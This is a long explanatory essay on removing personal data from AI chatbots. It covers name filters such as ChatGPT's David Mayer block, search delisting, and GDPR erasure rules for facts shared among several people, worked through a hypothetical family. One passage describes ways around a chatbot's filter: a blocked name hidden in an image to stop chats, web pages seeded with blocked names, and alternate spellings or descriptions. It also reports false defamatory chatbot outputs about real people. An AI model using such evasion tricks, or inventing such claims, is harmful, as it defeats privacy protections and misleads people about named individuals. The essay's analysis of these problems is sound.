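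We can mostly only guess at the reasons for those five blocks. Hood had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed misconduct by others. Turley had written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented, but he told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza had explained on social media how to use the right to be forgotten against ChatGPT, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI blocked his name in response to his own request. Zittrain had made no such request and apparently did not know why he was on the list.

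It is also unclear which David Mayer, if any, the filter was meant for. Users suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he said he had not asked for his name to be removed. Another David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already had trouble in the years before he died because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used his name, according to a *New York Times* article in the AI Incident Database's *Names Linked to Defamation Lawsuits Reportedly Spur Filtering Errors*.

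The filter also gave people a way to interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible letters inside an image of a mathematical equation. When ChatGPT processed the image, it stopped, and a user might not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could also add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. If Mara's name were on the list, someone could use it in the same ways.

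### People who share a name

The block affected everyone called David Mayer, a name that Ars Technica thought hundreds or thousands of people might share. In its example, a teacher asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a student with that name, and ChatGPT refuses, even though the request has nothing to do with the person the block was supposed to protect.

In *Could the right to erasure in data protection law break AI?*, Jon Baines argues that this kind of filter removes more than the requester's own data. Information is someone's personal data only if it relates to that person, and the name "Jon Baines" alone doesn't show which Jon Baines it refers to. One namesake runs a travel company and another is an ocean specialist. If a chatbot blocked the name at his request, it could interfere with a stranger's business and other people's freedom of expression.

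The argument is strongest for common names. A rare name can identify one person almost by itself, so filtering it might affect few or no strangers who share it. Even then, the filter could block true answers about people with different names, as it does for Wei.

Baines also asks, only partly as a joke, whether a language model would begin to fail if enough people made such requests. If one person in a thousand had a blocked name, a random class of 30 students would have about a 3 percent chance of including at least one of them, and the chance would rise to about 26 percent if one in a hundred did. The share of people affected could rise much faster than the number of requests, because blocking one common name affects everyone who has it.

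A company could reduce the harm to strangers by checking the context as well as the name. After OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer, ChatGPT responded to a question about him by asking which one the user meant, according to Entrepreneur. A filter could likewise distinguish between people with the same name and block only answers about the Mara Lind from Turku who is married to Tomas. But then the company would have to store her birthplace and her husband's name alongside her own. Distinguishing her more reliably would require storing more about her, including facts she asked the company to remove.

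### What search engines do instead

Search engines had to deal with names and shared pages long before chatbots did. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, found that a Google search for his name led to a 1998 newspaper announcement that implied he had been in financial trouble. In Google Spain (2014), the European Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published the page lawfully and keeps it online.

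The court's reasoning was specific to searches for a person's name. Such a search gives any internet user a "structured overview" of the information online about that person. It brings together details of private life that would otherwise be very difficult to connect, and lets the user build a profile. The court therefore treated the search engine's effect on privacy as separate from, and additional to, the newspaper's. It also said that privacy generally outweighs internet users' interest in finding the page, but that the balance can change with the sensitivity of the information and the person's role in public life.

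The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, describes the limit in the same way. Its *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) state that delisting a page generally removes it only from searches based on the requester's name. The page stays on its original website and in the search engine's index, and other searches can still find it. In exceptional cases, a search engine must erase its entry completely, for instance if it has stopped respecting a publisher's instructions not to index a page. The EDPB's newer factsheet, *Search engine delisting* (2026), repeats that keywords other than the name may still bring up the page.

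This arrangement suits pages about several people because a page can be removed from the results for one person's name and kept in the results for another's. Suppose a newspaper article describes Mara and Tomas's wedding. If Google delists it for "Mara Lind", the article is unchanged and still appears in searches for Tomas, but no longer in searches for her name. A review of Jonas's memoir could disappear from searches for Mara and still appear in searches for Jonas or the book's title. Wei's paper would keep both authors' names and remain available to anyone who searched for Wei or the subject.

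Mara would have a reasonable case for delisting the review. In its factsheet, the EDPB asks search engines to give extra protection to children's data and gives the example of an adult who wants to delist an embarrassing forum post from when they were 14. Mara's case is less straightforward because her brother wrote about her, and a search engine could invoke freedom of expression. Delisting would also only make the review harder to find, and Jonas could go on selling his book.

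### How far a chatbot could copy delisting

A chatbot could copy this approach by checking what the user asks about instead of whether the answer contains a name. It would leave out the facts for which the company had accepted Mara Lind's request if a user asked about her, but would answer questions about Tomas, Wei or the memoir normally, mentioning Mara where necessary. Tomas's biography could then include his marriage, and Wei's citation would be complete.

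Such a rule would also be narrower than a name filter. A search engine normally handles each web address separately, so it can delist the wedding article and keep Mara's page at her workplace. A chatbot could similarly withhold information about her illness while answering questions about her research. The company would need to store pairs of names and facts, and recognise each fact however the model worded it.

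The comparison with search engines is imperfect because chatbot users can ask follow-up questions that rely on earlier answers. A user could ask whom Tomas married, receive Mara's name, and then ask, "What else do you know about her?" The second question doesn't name Mara Lind, but it has the same effect as searching for her name. The chatbot would have to work out whom "her" refers to and apply the rule to that question too. Otherwise, a user could start with a question about Tomas and obtain the kind of profile of Mara that concerned the court.

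Chatbots also do some of the work that search engines leave to users. A search for Tomas gives a list of pages, and the user has to open one and notice Mara's name. A chatbot can take her name from one page, look for her on others and combine the results in one paragraph. The company could restrict this combining for people on its list, allowing single mentions of Mara in answers about others but no summary of her life. That would be closer to the court's reasoning than a rule that checks only the user's first question, but harder to apply consistently.

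### What companies offer now

Four large AI companies accept some form of request about personal information, but they differ in what people can ask for. OpenAI lets anyone make a request about ChatGPT's responses, with or without an account. A legally authorised representative can also ask on someone else's behalf. Tomas would therefore need legal authority to request the removal of Mara's birthplace, but he could make his own request about their marriage because it concerns him too. OpenAI does not describe how it keeps information out of responses once it accepts a request.

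According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying questions and answers, updated in October 2026, people covered by laws such as the GDPR may have a right to object to the use of their data or to have inaccurate data in Gemini's answers corrected. They can write to Google's help centre or choose "Report legal issue" below an answer. Reporting an answer is convenient for the person reading it, but Mara would first have to find out what Gemini produces about her.

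Anthropic asks people who are worried about personal data in Claude's responses to send details such as their name, the prompt and screenshots of the answer. It says it considers each case under local law and may refuse, for example if there is a public interest in keeping the information available. It does not link the personal data it collects incidentally for training to particular individuals, which limits its ability to find everything about one person in that data. Anthropic also says it uses techniques to make Claude less likely to reproduce training data.

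Meta is the most explicit about information from other people. It warns in its objection form that it may still use information about someone who has objected if another person mentions them in a public post or caption, or shares a public image they appear in. Mara's objection might therefore not stop Meta from training on Tomas's public posts about their marriage. This is similar to deletion-as-control, which lets each person control what they contributed but not what others wrote about them.

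Meta's objection form covers only certain uses of data, such as those Meta bases on its own legitimate interests. A separate form covers information from third parties. According to Redact, Meta states on that form that it offers no way to access, correct or delete third-party information that may be used for AI, although it reviews requests under local law.

These descriptions don't show how often companies use name filters today. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* says AI companies seem to have adopted output filtering instead of removing data from models. That doesn't establish whether filtering satisfies a legal duty to erase.

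### The complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Sometimes a chatbot invents a story about someone. In March 2025, noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation, filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. Holmen, who had never been accused of a crime, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence.

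The story also contained some true details. Holmen has three sons, Trondheim is his hometown, and the age difference between the boys in the story was close to the real one. These details could make the rest more believable to someone who knew the family. The answer also gave false information about his sons, although ChatGPT didn't name them and the complaint was in his name alone.

A filter on Holmen's name would stop this answer. It would probably protect his sons as well, since the story is connected to them through his name. But it would also stop ChatGPT from giving true answers about him, and the model could still contain whatever associations produced the false one.

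noyb asked for a different remedy. It wanted the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it would produce accurate results about Holmen. It based this on the GDPR's requirement that companies take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data. On that argument, blocking his name would be incomplete, because silence is not an accurate answer. The complaint also requested a temporary limit on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. A warning to users would not be enough either, according to a noyb lawyer whom TechCrunch quoted, because a company can't spread false information and then add that it may not be true.

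OpenAI said the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb had already acknowledged in the complaint that a newer model could search the web and might be less likely to repeat the story, but noted that the original conversation still existed.

Much of the complaint concerns which country's authority should handle it. OpenAI has an office in Ireland, which could give the Irish authority the lead. noyb argues that the company makes the relevant decisions in the United States, and that Norway's authority can therefore handle the complaint itself.

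### Ways around a filter

A filter that looks for exact words misses former surnames and descriptions such as "Tomas's wife", as does a forget set chosen by name. A user could also ask for Mara's name in Cyrillic letters. Search engines face a similar problem. The European Court of Human Rights judgment in *Hurbain v. Belgium* drew on guidelines that extend the right to delisting to different versions of a name, including family names and other spellings. A chatbot's list could include such variants too, but each addition might match more strangers.

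Web search weakens a filter less than it weakens unlearning. After unlearning removes Mara's birthplace from the model, a search can still find it in a newspaper. A filter that checks the final answer can catch her name wherever the information came from. Because its article contained the blocked names, Ars Technica expected ChatGPT to have trouble answering questions about it. But the newspaper's information would get through if the company filtered only what the model produced from memory, or if the answer left out her name.

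Delisting would not prevent this either. A page missing from searches for "Mara Lind" can still appear when a chatbot searches for Tomas, and the chatbot can then use the page's information about his wife. OpenAI tells people that a successful request about ChatGPT does not remove anything from external websites or search engines, so Mara would have to contact those separately.

The list of blocked names is itself sensitive because it can show who has complained to the company, threatened to sue it or asked for privacy. In 2024, users found names on ChatGPT's list by typing them in and watching for errors, then speculated publicly about each person's reasons. The Independent reported concerns about the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide information draws attention to it. An error message in response to Mara's name could lead a colleague who had never wondered about her past to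 look into it elsewhere.

Keeping the list on a secure computer would not solve this, because anyone who can use the chatbot can test a name. A visible block would also fail deletion-as-confidentiality, since it reveals that something happened involving Mara's name. The company could make the block harder to detect by having the chatbot respond as it does about people it has no information about. But Tomas and Wei would then find it harder to learn why answers about them had changed, and to object.

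## Data protection law when one record concerns several people

Tomas and Wei could challenge a change made at Mara's request only if they had their own legal claim to the facts involved. In Europe they do, because the GDPR protects everyone a piece of information concerns, including people who have never dealt with the company that holds it. Each person the information concerns is called a data subject, and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is called the controller. But data subjects exercise their rights individually, and the GDPR gives a controller little guidance when Mara wants a fact erased and Tomas wants it kept.

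### When a company has to erase personal data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, so "Tomas's wife was born in Turku" can be personal data about his wife, Mara, without containing her name. Nolte and colleagues point out that publication does not change this, so her birthplace is still her personal data after a newspaper has printed it.

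A controller needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one of the six that Article 6 allows, but a company that copies text from the web can hardly get consent from everyone the text mentions. It is more likely to rely on a legitimate interest, its own or a third party's. This basis applies only if the data subject's interests do not override that interest. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that AI developers can use this basis, as Varytimidou explains in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*.

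Under Article 17, Mara can have data about her erased on any of these grounds:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it had.
- She withdraws her consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
- She objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
- The company used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the company to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from her when she was a child.

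Mara would probably object. Article 21 lets her do so for reasons related to her particular situation, and the company must then stop processing her data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or it needs the data for a legal claim.

Article 17 also lets a company refuse to erase data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, or legal claims. The company can also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest, research or statistics.

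None of these exceptions mentions another data subject who wants the data kept. Article 15, on the right of access, entitles people to a copy of their data, but under its fourth paragraph the copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Article 20, on moving data from one service to another, has the same limit, but Article 17 does not. A company could still consider Tomas's interests when it weighs Mara's objection, but Article 17 does not require it to find out what they are.

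### One exam script, two data subjects

The EU's Court of Justice recognised in *Nowak* (2017) that the same words can be personal data of two people. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed a professional exam and wanted to see his marked script. The Irish data protection commissioner considered that exam scripts were not generally personal data.

The court disagreed. It held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The examiner's comments met this test for Nowak because they gave an opinion of his performance, served to evaluate him and could affect his career. The comments were also information about the examiner, but the court found that they were still information about Nowak.

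The court had no competing claims between Nowak and the examiner to resolve. It added that a candidate might be entitled to have both the answers and the examiner's comments destroyed once nobody could challenge the result any more, but it did not discuss whether an examiner could insist on keeping them.

The court returned to opinions in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case about comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so there is no need to examine the opinion's purpose or effect to establish that link. By this reasoning, the passage about the illness in Jonas's memoir is Mara's personal data because it describes her health, and at least the opinions in it are also Jonas's personal data because he expressed them.

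### When only one legal basis survives

In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Andrew Cormack (2023) uses *Nowak* as the starting point for a general analysis of what he calls entangled personal data, which is information that relates to more than one identifiable person. He argues that a controller should examine its duties to all these people together. The controller needs a legal basis for each person, and the bases may differ.

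Cormack illustrates this with two rating systems. On the German website Spickmich, pupils voluntarily rated their teachers, which he treats as consent, while the site relied on a legitimate interest to process the teachers' data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice approved the site, which collected scores on fixed topics, limited who could see them, and let teachers block individual ratings. The Italian data protection authority rejected Mevaluate, a planned register that would have rated people's reputations using sources such as customer complaints. Customers could choose what to write, but workers could lose contracts because of it and could correct mistakes only afterwards.

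Two people's legal positions can also begin to differ later, when one of them objects. Suppose a company relies on a legitimate interest to use the fact that Mara and Tomas are married. If Mara objects successfully, the company loses its basis for using her data. Its basis for using Tomas's data is unchanged, but the marriage is a fact about both of them. Cormack concludes that continuing to use that fact may still be unlawful.

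On a strict reading, this gives each person a veto over the use of shared facts. Tomas's consent alone would not allow the fact of the marriage to be used, because he can consent only for his own data. Cormack makes the same point about DNA tests, where the donor's consent is not enough to process information about relatives.

The veto is limited, though, because an objection does not succeed automatically. Article 21 does not specify whose interests can count as compelling grounds for continuing to process the data, and Article 6 lets a controller rely on a third party's legitimate interest. A company could therefore argue that Tomas's interest in an accurate biography outweighs Mara's objection. A service that relies on consent could not make this argument, because people can withdraw consent without giving a reason.

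Erasure can also harm the person who did not request it. Cormack's main concern is that someone may need the data to support a legal claim or protect their rights. Article 18 allows for such a need, but it does not require the controller to tell that person that the data will soon be erased. Article 19 requires a controller to notify anyone to whom it has disclosed the data. If the AI company has licensed its model to another firm, it may therefore have to tell that firm about Mara's request, but it has no corresponding duty to tell Tomas.

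Deleting facts from a chatbot carries less risk of losing evidence than deleting them from a personnel file. If deletion removes Mara and Wei's paper from the model, the journal still has it, and Wei can still prove who wrote it. Wei is more likely to suffer because the chatbot omits the paper, or attributes it to someone else, when people ask about Wei's work.

### What a controller can do instead

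Cormack's first remedy is restriction under Article 18. The controller keeps the data but may use them only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for an important public interest. People can ask for restriction while a controller checks a disputed fact or considers an objection. They can also ask for it instead of erasure if the controller used their data unlawfully, or if the controller no longer needs the data but they need them for a legal claim.

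Restriction suits disputes that nobody can settle. If Mara remembers her illness one way and Jonas another, the memoir can record his memory accurately and still be wrong about her health. Cormack says Article 18 appears to allow restriction to continue indefinitely when the controller cannot verify who is right. If the controller still has to use the information for a permitted purpose, he suggests attaching the other person's reply. A chatbot could similarly note, when describing the book, that Jonas's sister disputes the passage.

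An engineer can't mark a single fact in a language model as restricted, but filtering the model's answers comes close. A filter therefore looks more like restriction than erasure, although every use of the model still involves the weights that contain the fact.

The second remedy, anonymisation, removes the link to the person who objected and keeps the rest of the record. If Mara objects, "Wei and a coauthor wrote the paper" hides her identity reasonably well from someone who knows nothing else about the paper. But "Tomas is married" doesn't hide his spouse's identity from anyone who knows the family. Anonymisation may also harm Wei, if Wei wants the record to show that Mara was the coauthor.

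Cormack puts most of the responsibility on controllers, who should work out before using entangled data how they will respond if one person objects. They should also change the source of the data or add safeguards when people's interests differ widely. Regulators can investigate a controller without waiting for a complaint or proof of harm, which helps relatives who don't know that a company holds anything about them. No safeguard will be enough for some uses, and Cormack thinks controllers should avoid those. An AI company that has already trained a model on the whole web can no longer make these decisions before using the data.

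### A test for access, but not for erasure

British law gives controllers much more guidance on access requests. In *Can we refuse a SAR if it involves information about other people?* (2025), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, sets out three steps for handling a subject access request (SAR) that involves information about someone else.

1. The organisation checks whether it can answer without revealing information that identifies the other person. Removing a name is sometimes enough. In one example, a man asks for the file on his noise complaint, and he would recognise his neighbour even with the name blacked out.
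2. If it can't, it considers whether the other person consents. It does not have to ask, and sometimes it shouldn't, for instance if asking would reveal the request to someone who ought not to know about it.
3. Without consent, it decides whether disclosure is reasonable anyway. It considers the type of information, any duty of confidence, any refusal by the other person, what the requester already knows and how much the information matters to them.

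The decision on disclosure can differ for each person named in a document. If a social services file covers the requester, a relative and a social worker, the council can normally disclose the social worker's information, because the social worker wrote the reports as part of the job. To disclose the relative's information, it needs the relative's consent or a good reason to proceed without it. The ICO also tells organisations to record the reasons for their decisions.

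The British exemption covers details such as the source of the data as well as the data themselves. Cormack found a gap here in the GDPR, because Article 15(4)'s protection of other people applies only to the copy of the data. He sees no clear ground for an EU company to withhold Jonas's name if Mara asks where it learned about her illness, even if naming him would cause trouble between them.

This test does not extend to erasure. It rests on a statutory exemption that limits what an organisation has to disclose, and neither Article 17 nor the French regulator's 2026 guidance on AI models contains an equivalent exemption for deletion. The right-hand column below is a hypothetical adaptation of the three steps to erasure.

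| Step | Access request | Erasure request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can the company answer without identifying anyone else? | Can it erase the requester's data without changing anyone else's? |
| 2 | Does the other person consent to disclosure? | Does the other person agree to the erasure? |
| 3 | Is it reasonable to disclose without consent? | Is it reasonable to erase without agreement? |

Mara's birthplace would pass the first step in principle, since it identifies nobody else. Even that is uncertain in a real model, because erasing one person's birthplace can make the model less accurate about other people's. Her marriage and the paper would go on to the second step, where the company could not ask Tomas or Wei without revealing her request. The ICO's factors would be only partly useful at the third step. For example, whether the requester already knows the information matters for disclosure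 but is irrelevant to whether Wei should lose credit for a paper.

### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

All of this applies to a company's training texts and to its chatbot's answers. Whether it also applies to the model depends on whether the weights contain personal data, a question regulators have disputed since at least 2023.

The data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg, the HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models don't store personal data. Its main argument concerns tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. The Court of Justice has treated vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses as personal data, but the HmbBfDI argues that those serve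 to identify a particular thing or person, while a fragment such as "ller" does not.

Researchers have extracted personal information from models, but Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, did not think this proved that models contain personal data. A model can produce a true statement by coincidence, and checking whether it came from the training text requires access to that text. Under EU case law, a person is not identifiable if identifying them would take disproportionate effort or illegal means, and the authority thought attacks on models might involve both. It concluded that people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the underlying model. Denmark's authority had already compared models to statistical reports, which contain conclusions drawn from personal data but not the data itself.

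Nolte and colleagues give four replies. The format of information is irrelevant in law, so a photograph is personal data even though its file is a string of numbers. Unlike a statistical report, a language model can answer a question about a named individual. Personal data need not be accurate, so errors in a model's output do not exempt it from the law. Finally, they changed a fact about a president in an experiment with GPT-J, which suggests that the fact was already stored in the model's weights.

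The argument from fragments seems logically weak to me, since the individual letters on a printed page don't identify anyone either.

The point about coincidence is stronger, especially for private people. A model that guesses Mara's birthplace from her surname relies on other people's data.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB took a position between the two. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities have to judge each case. In a presentation on the opinion, the EDPB (2025) gives two conditions for anonymity. It must be very unlikely that anyone could either extract the personal data used to create the model directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it. Nolte and colleagues consider this a very high bar.

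In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to the German federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), Pesch (2025) accepts that a model could count as anonymous even if some data can be extracted, provided that identifying anyone is not reasonably likely. But she thinks publicly available general-purpose models are very likely or certain to allow at least some people to be identified, since a user may only have to type "Who is" and a name. She also reports, citing two independent sources, that the HmbBfDI explicitly gave up its view at a 2025 court hearing in Cologne. The BfDI (2025) has likewise stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data.

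California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The final text refers to systems, not weights, so a company might argue that a chatbot with a reliable filter is no longer capable of outputting the information. California's right to delete is also narrower than the EU's. It covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, which would not obviously include what Jonas wrote about Mara.

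The dispute also affects Mara's relatives. If the weights contain no personal data, she can demand only a change in the chatbot's answers, and a filter could fully satisfy her request. If the weights do contain personal data, they contain Tomas's too, and an unlearning method that alters facts about him processes his data. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A model that can no longer identify Tomas's employer may not breach that rule, but one that starts to give the wrong employer might. If the weights contain personal data, Tomas therefore has a claim against careless unlearning that he would not have under the HmbBfDI's view.

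Deleting supporting facts also becomes harder to justify. The easiest way to stop a model from revealing that Iris is Mara's child was to erase who Iris's father and brother are. Those facts don't mention Mara, but one could argue under *Nowak* that they relate to her by their effect, since they help a user identify her as Iris's mother. No court appears to have considered such an argument, and Iris could answer that her mother's right to erasure does not cover facts about Iris's father.

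### What the French regulator expects from developers

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gives developers the most detailed instructions in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026). It considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, so people can exercise their rights over the model as well as the training texts. It wants companies to tell each requester which of these they have acted on.

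The first difficulty is finding the person's data in the model. The CNIL accepts that a developer generally can't identify everything its model has memorised about someone, and that it need not keep extra data just to do so. Mara can help by supplying web addresses or prompts that reveal the information. The CNIL also recommends that developers keep their own test prompts and show requesters examples of the output. If the developer finds nothing in its tests but can't rule out memorisation, it should say so.

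The company then weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do against the feasibility and cost of complying. The CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks a developer to erase her from a large language model, which would require very expensive retraining, and the developer may in principle refuse. In the second, a model built for insurers reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. Mara's illness is closer to the insurance claim because it is sensitive and she is not a public figure, but the model in her case is as expensive to retrain as the one in the first example.

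The CNIL considers retraining the most effective solution. If retraining would be disproportionate, it recommends filters, as long as the company can show that users can't get around them. It prefers filters that use general rules to detect and disguise personal data in answers, rather than a list of people who have objected, because such a list can reveal who is on it.

A general rule would avoid singling Mara out, but it could hide much more about other people. If the chatbot disguised every private person's name, Wei's name would disappear from the citation along with Mara's, and Tomas's biography would no longer name him. The guidance mentions the rights of other data subjects when it discusses copies of training data under the right of access, but its weighing of erasure requests includes only the requester's side and the company's.

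The CNIL expects these answers to change and warns that developers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse. The CNIL also planned to clarify further in 2026 how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

### Copies in other companies' models

Mara may not know which company to ask. Developers often build new models from existing ones, and personal data in the original can pass to all of them. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for derived models that are hard to trace. If Mara complains about a customer service chatbot, its operator may have inherited the information from a model it did not train. If she goes to the original developer instead, the chatbot may still contain the information.

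The developer's duties depend on how it distributes the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it has only its own copy to update. If it has supplied the model to particular firms, Article 19 requires it to tell them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it has published the weights, Article 17(2) requires reasonable steps to inform other controllers. Informing them is close to impossible for a model such as Llama, which people have downloaded more than a billion times. Graßhoff and colleagues note that Article 17(2) has no counterpart for corrections. So if Mara asked a developer to record her divorce, it would have no such duty to inform people who had downloaded a model that still describes her as married.

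Lawyers also disagree on whether Mara can insist on retraining. Graßhoff and colleagues contrast the CNIL's position with that of Juliussen and co-authors, who argue that Article 17 supports a demand for full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee. Graßhoff and colleagues also worry about the rule that a controller need not collect extra information just to identify someone. The rule protects privacy, but a company could exploit it by claiming that it can't find anyone in its model.

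Complying with a deletion request can itself expose personal data. Someone who has both the old and the new version of a model can compare their answers and may be able to reconstruct what the company deleted. Pesch adds that removing some data can make the remaining data easier to extract, as happened with the email addresses in the retraining experiment described earlier. She therefore thinks a filter may sometimes serve people's interests adequately. Graßhoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure, because filters leave the data in the model. They also think unlearning may conflict with the GDPR's requirements of fairness and accuracy, because it can affect some groups of people more than others.

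### Rulings and reform

The EU's highest court had not ruled on personal data in language models when the HmbBfDI published its paper in July 2024. In May 2025, a German court ruled on a related question when the Higher Regional Court of Cologne declined to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. Pesch severely criticises the judgment, arguing that the court accepted unsupported claims about the risks and may not have understood that Meta was training a general-purpose model.

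European authorities have also examined how organisations handle erasure in general. The EDPB chose the subject because people use the right to erasure, and complain about it, more often than most other rights. Its report, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), draws on work by 32 authorities covering 764 controllers, according to CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*. Nine of the authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the others gathered information.

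The law may soon change. On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR and other digital rules, which the Council of the EU announced in *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). *Nowak* would therefore remain relevant. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data, and that the Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. The privacy organisation noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes" for AI. If the final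 law gives developers a firmer legal basis for training, people like Mara may find it harder to show that a company used their data unlawfully, and may depend more on the right to object.

### The memoir, the paper and the marriage

Mara's strongest claim concerns the illness. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data, with a limited set of exceptions. One covers information that the person has clearly made public herself. This exception does not apply to the memoir, because Jonas published it. If Mara also described the illness on a public forum, the company could rely on the exception for what she wrote there, but not obviously for details that only Jonas revealed. One of the CNIL's examples of data that a company must erase from its training collection is sensitive data held without a valid exception.

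Freedom of expression protects Jonas's right to publish, and Article 85 requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with literary work. It is unsettled whether an AI company can rely on an author's freedom when its chatbot summarises the book. The court in Google Spain judged the search engine separately from the newspaper, which suggests that the company needs its own justification for the chatbot's answers. Mara therefore has a good case for keeping the illness out of answers about her. Her case is weaker when a user asks what the memoir is about, because readers have an interest in an accurate description of the book.

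The paper is the easiest of the three to keep. Authorship is non-sensitive professional information that Mara and Wei chose to publish. If Mara objects, the company can point to Wei's interest in receiving credit and the public's interest in a correct record. The company should not name Wei as the sole author, since that would make Wei's data inaccurate. The research exception probably won't help, because a company running a general chatbot does not hold the citation for its own research. If Mara had a serious reason to object, such as a stalker tracing her through her work, crediting the paper to "Wei and a coauthor" might be a fair compromise. No rule specifies how strong her reason would have to be.

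The law is least clear on the marriage. Neither spouse is a public figure, so the company has little reason of its own to tell strangers about it, and Mara's objection might well succeed. On Cormack's strict reading, the company would then have to stop naming her even in answers about Tomas. If Tomas's interest counts as a compelling ground, the company could continue to name her. The GDPR does not settle which reading is correct, and it gives Tomas no general right to have true information about himself kept in a model. If he needed the fact for a legal claim, such as one over property, he could ask for restriction instead of erasure, but he would have to know about Mara's request in time. The company has no duty to tell him, and if the two have separated, Mara may have good reason not to want him told.

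## Whether consent to removal is individual or shared

When Mara asks a company to remove her marriage from a language model, the law only partly settles whether Tomas's wishes count. The company still has to decide, and could follow any of five simple rules.

1. **The requester alone decides.** The company removes facts that name Mara if she asks, and consults nobody else.
2. **Everyone concerned must agree.** The company removes a fact only if every person it concerns accepts the removal.
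3. **Any one person may demand removal.** A single demand is enough, even if everyone else wants to keep the fact.
4. **Any one person may demand preservation.** The company can remove a fact unless someone it concerns objects.
5. **The controller weighs the interests and gives notice.** The company tells the people concerned, considers their reasons and decides.

The first and third rules overlap, because Tomas can make a request too. But a fact can concern someone it doesn't name, so Iris could use the third rule, though not the first, to have her parents' marriage removed. The second and fourth rules differ when someone doesn't reply. If Tomas never answers the company's letter, the marriage stays in the model under the second rule but can be removed under the fourth.

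The table assumes that Mara wants removal and that the others want to keep the facts about themselves. Its last column covers her narrower request to remove the fact that Iris is her child. The smallest deletion that prevented users from working out this relationship was erasing who Iris's father and brother are.

| Rule | Marriage to Tomas | Paper with Wei | Illness in Jonas's memoir | Erasing Iris's father and brother |
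|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester alone | Goes | Goes, or loses Mara's name | Goes | Not allowed, because these facts don't name Mara |
| Everyone agrees | Stays | Stays | Stays | Not allowed |
| One can remove | Goes | Goes, or loses Mara's name | Goes | Allowed, if revealing Mara's link to Iris makes them concern her |
| One can preserve | Stays | Stays | Stays | Not allowed |
| Controller weighs | Depends on each spouse's reasons | Probably stays | Probably goes from answers about Mara | Probably not allowed |

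### Who counts as concerned

Every rule except the first depends on a list of the people a fact concerns, which is hard to draw up. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) describes three ways in which one person's privacy depends on others. In a tie-based dependency, an observer learns about someone through their family, friends or other associates, as when Tomas's social media page names his wife. In a similarity-based dependency, the observer draws conclusions about someone from people who resemble them, as when a model guesses that someone called Lind comes from Turku. In a difference-based dependency, what people reveal about themselves can show how they differ from others.

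Deleting someone can make their absence noticeable. If a chatbot names the spouse of every manager at the shipyard except Tomas, the omission suggests that somebody requested the deletion.

A company could at least try to contact the few people who have ties to Mara. But it could not ask everyone who is merely similar to her, such as everyone called Lind, though each of them contributes a little to the guess about her birthplace. A rule based on agreement can therefore work only for people with ties to the person being removed, and perhaps for close biological relatives.

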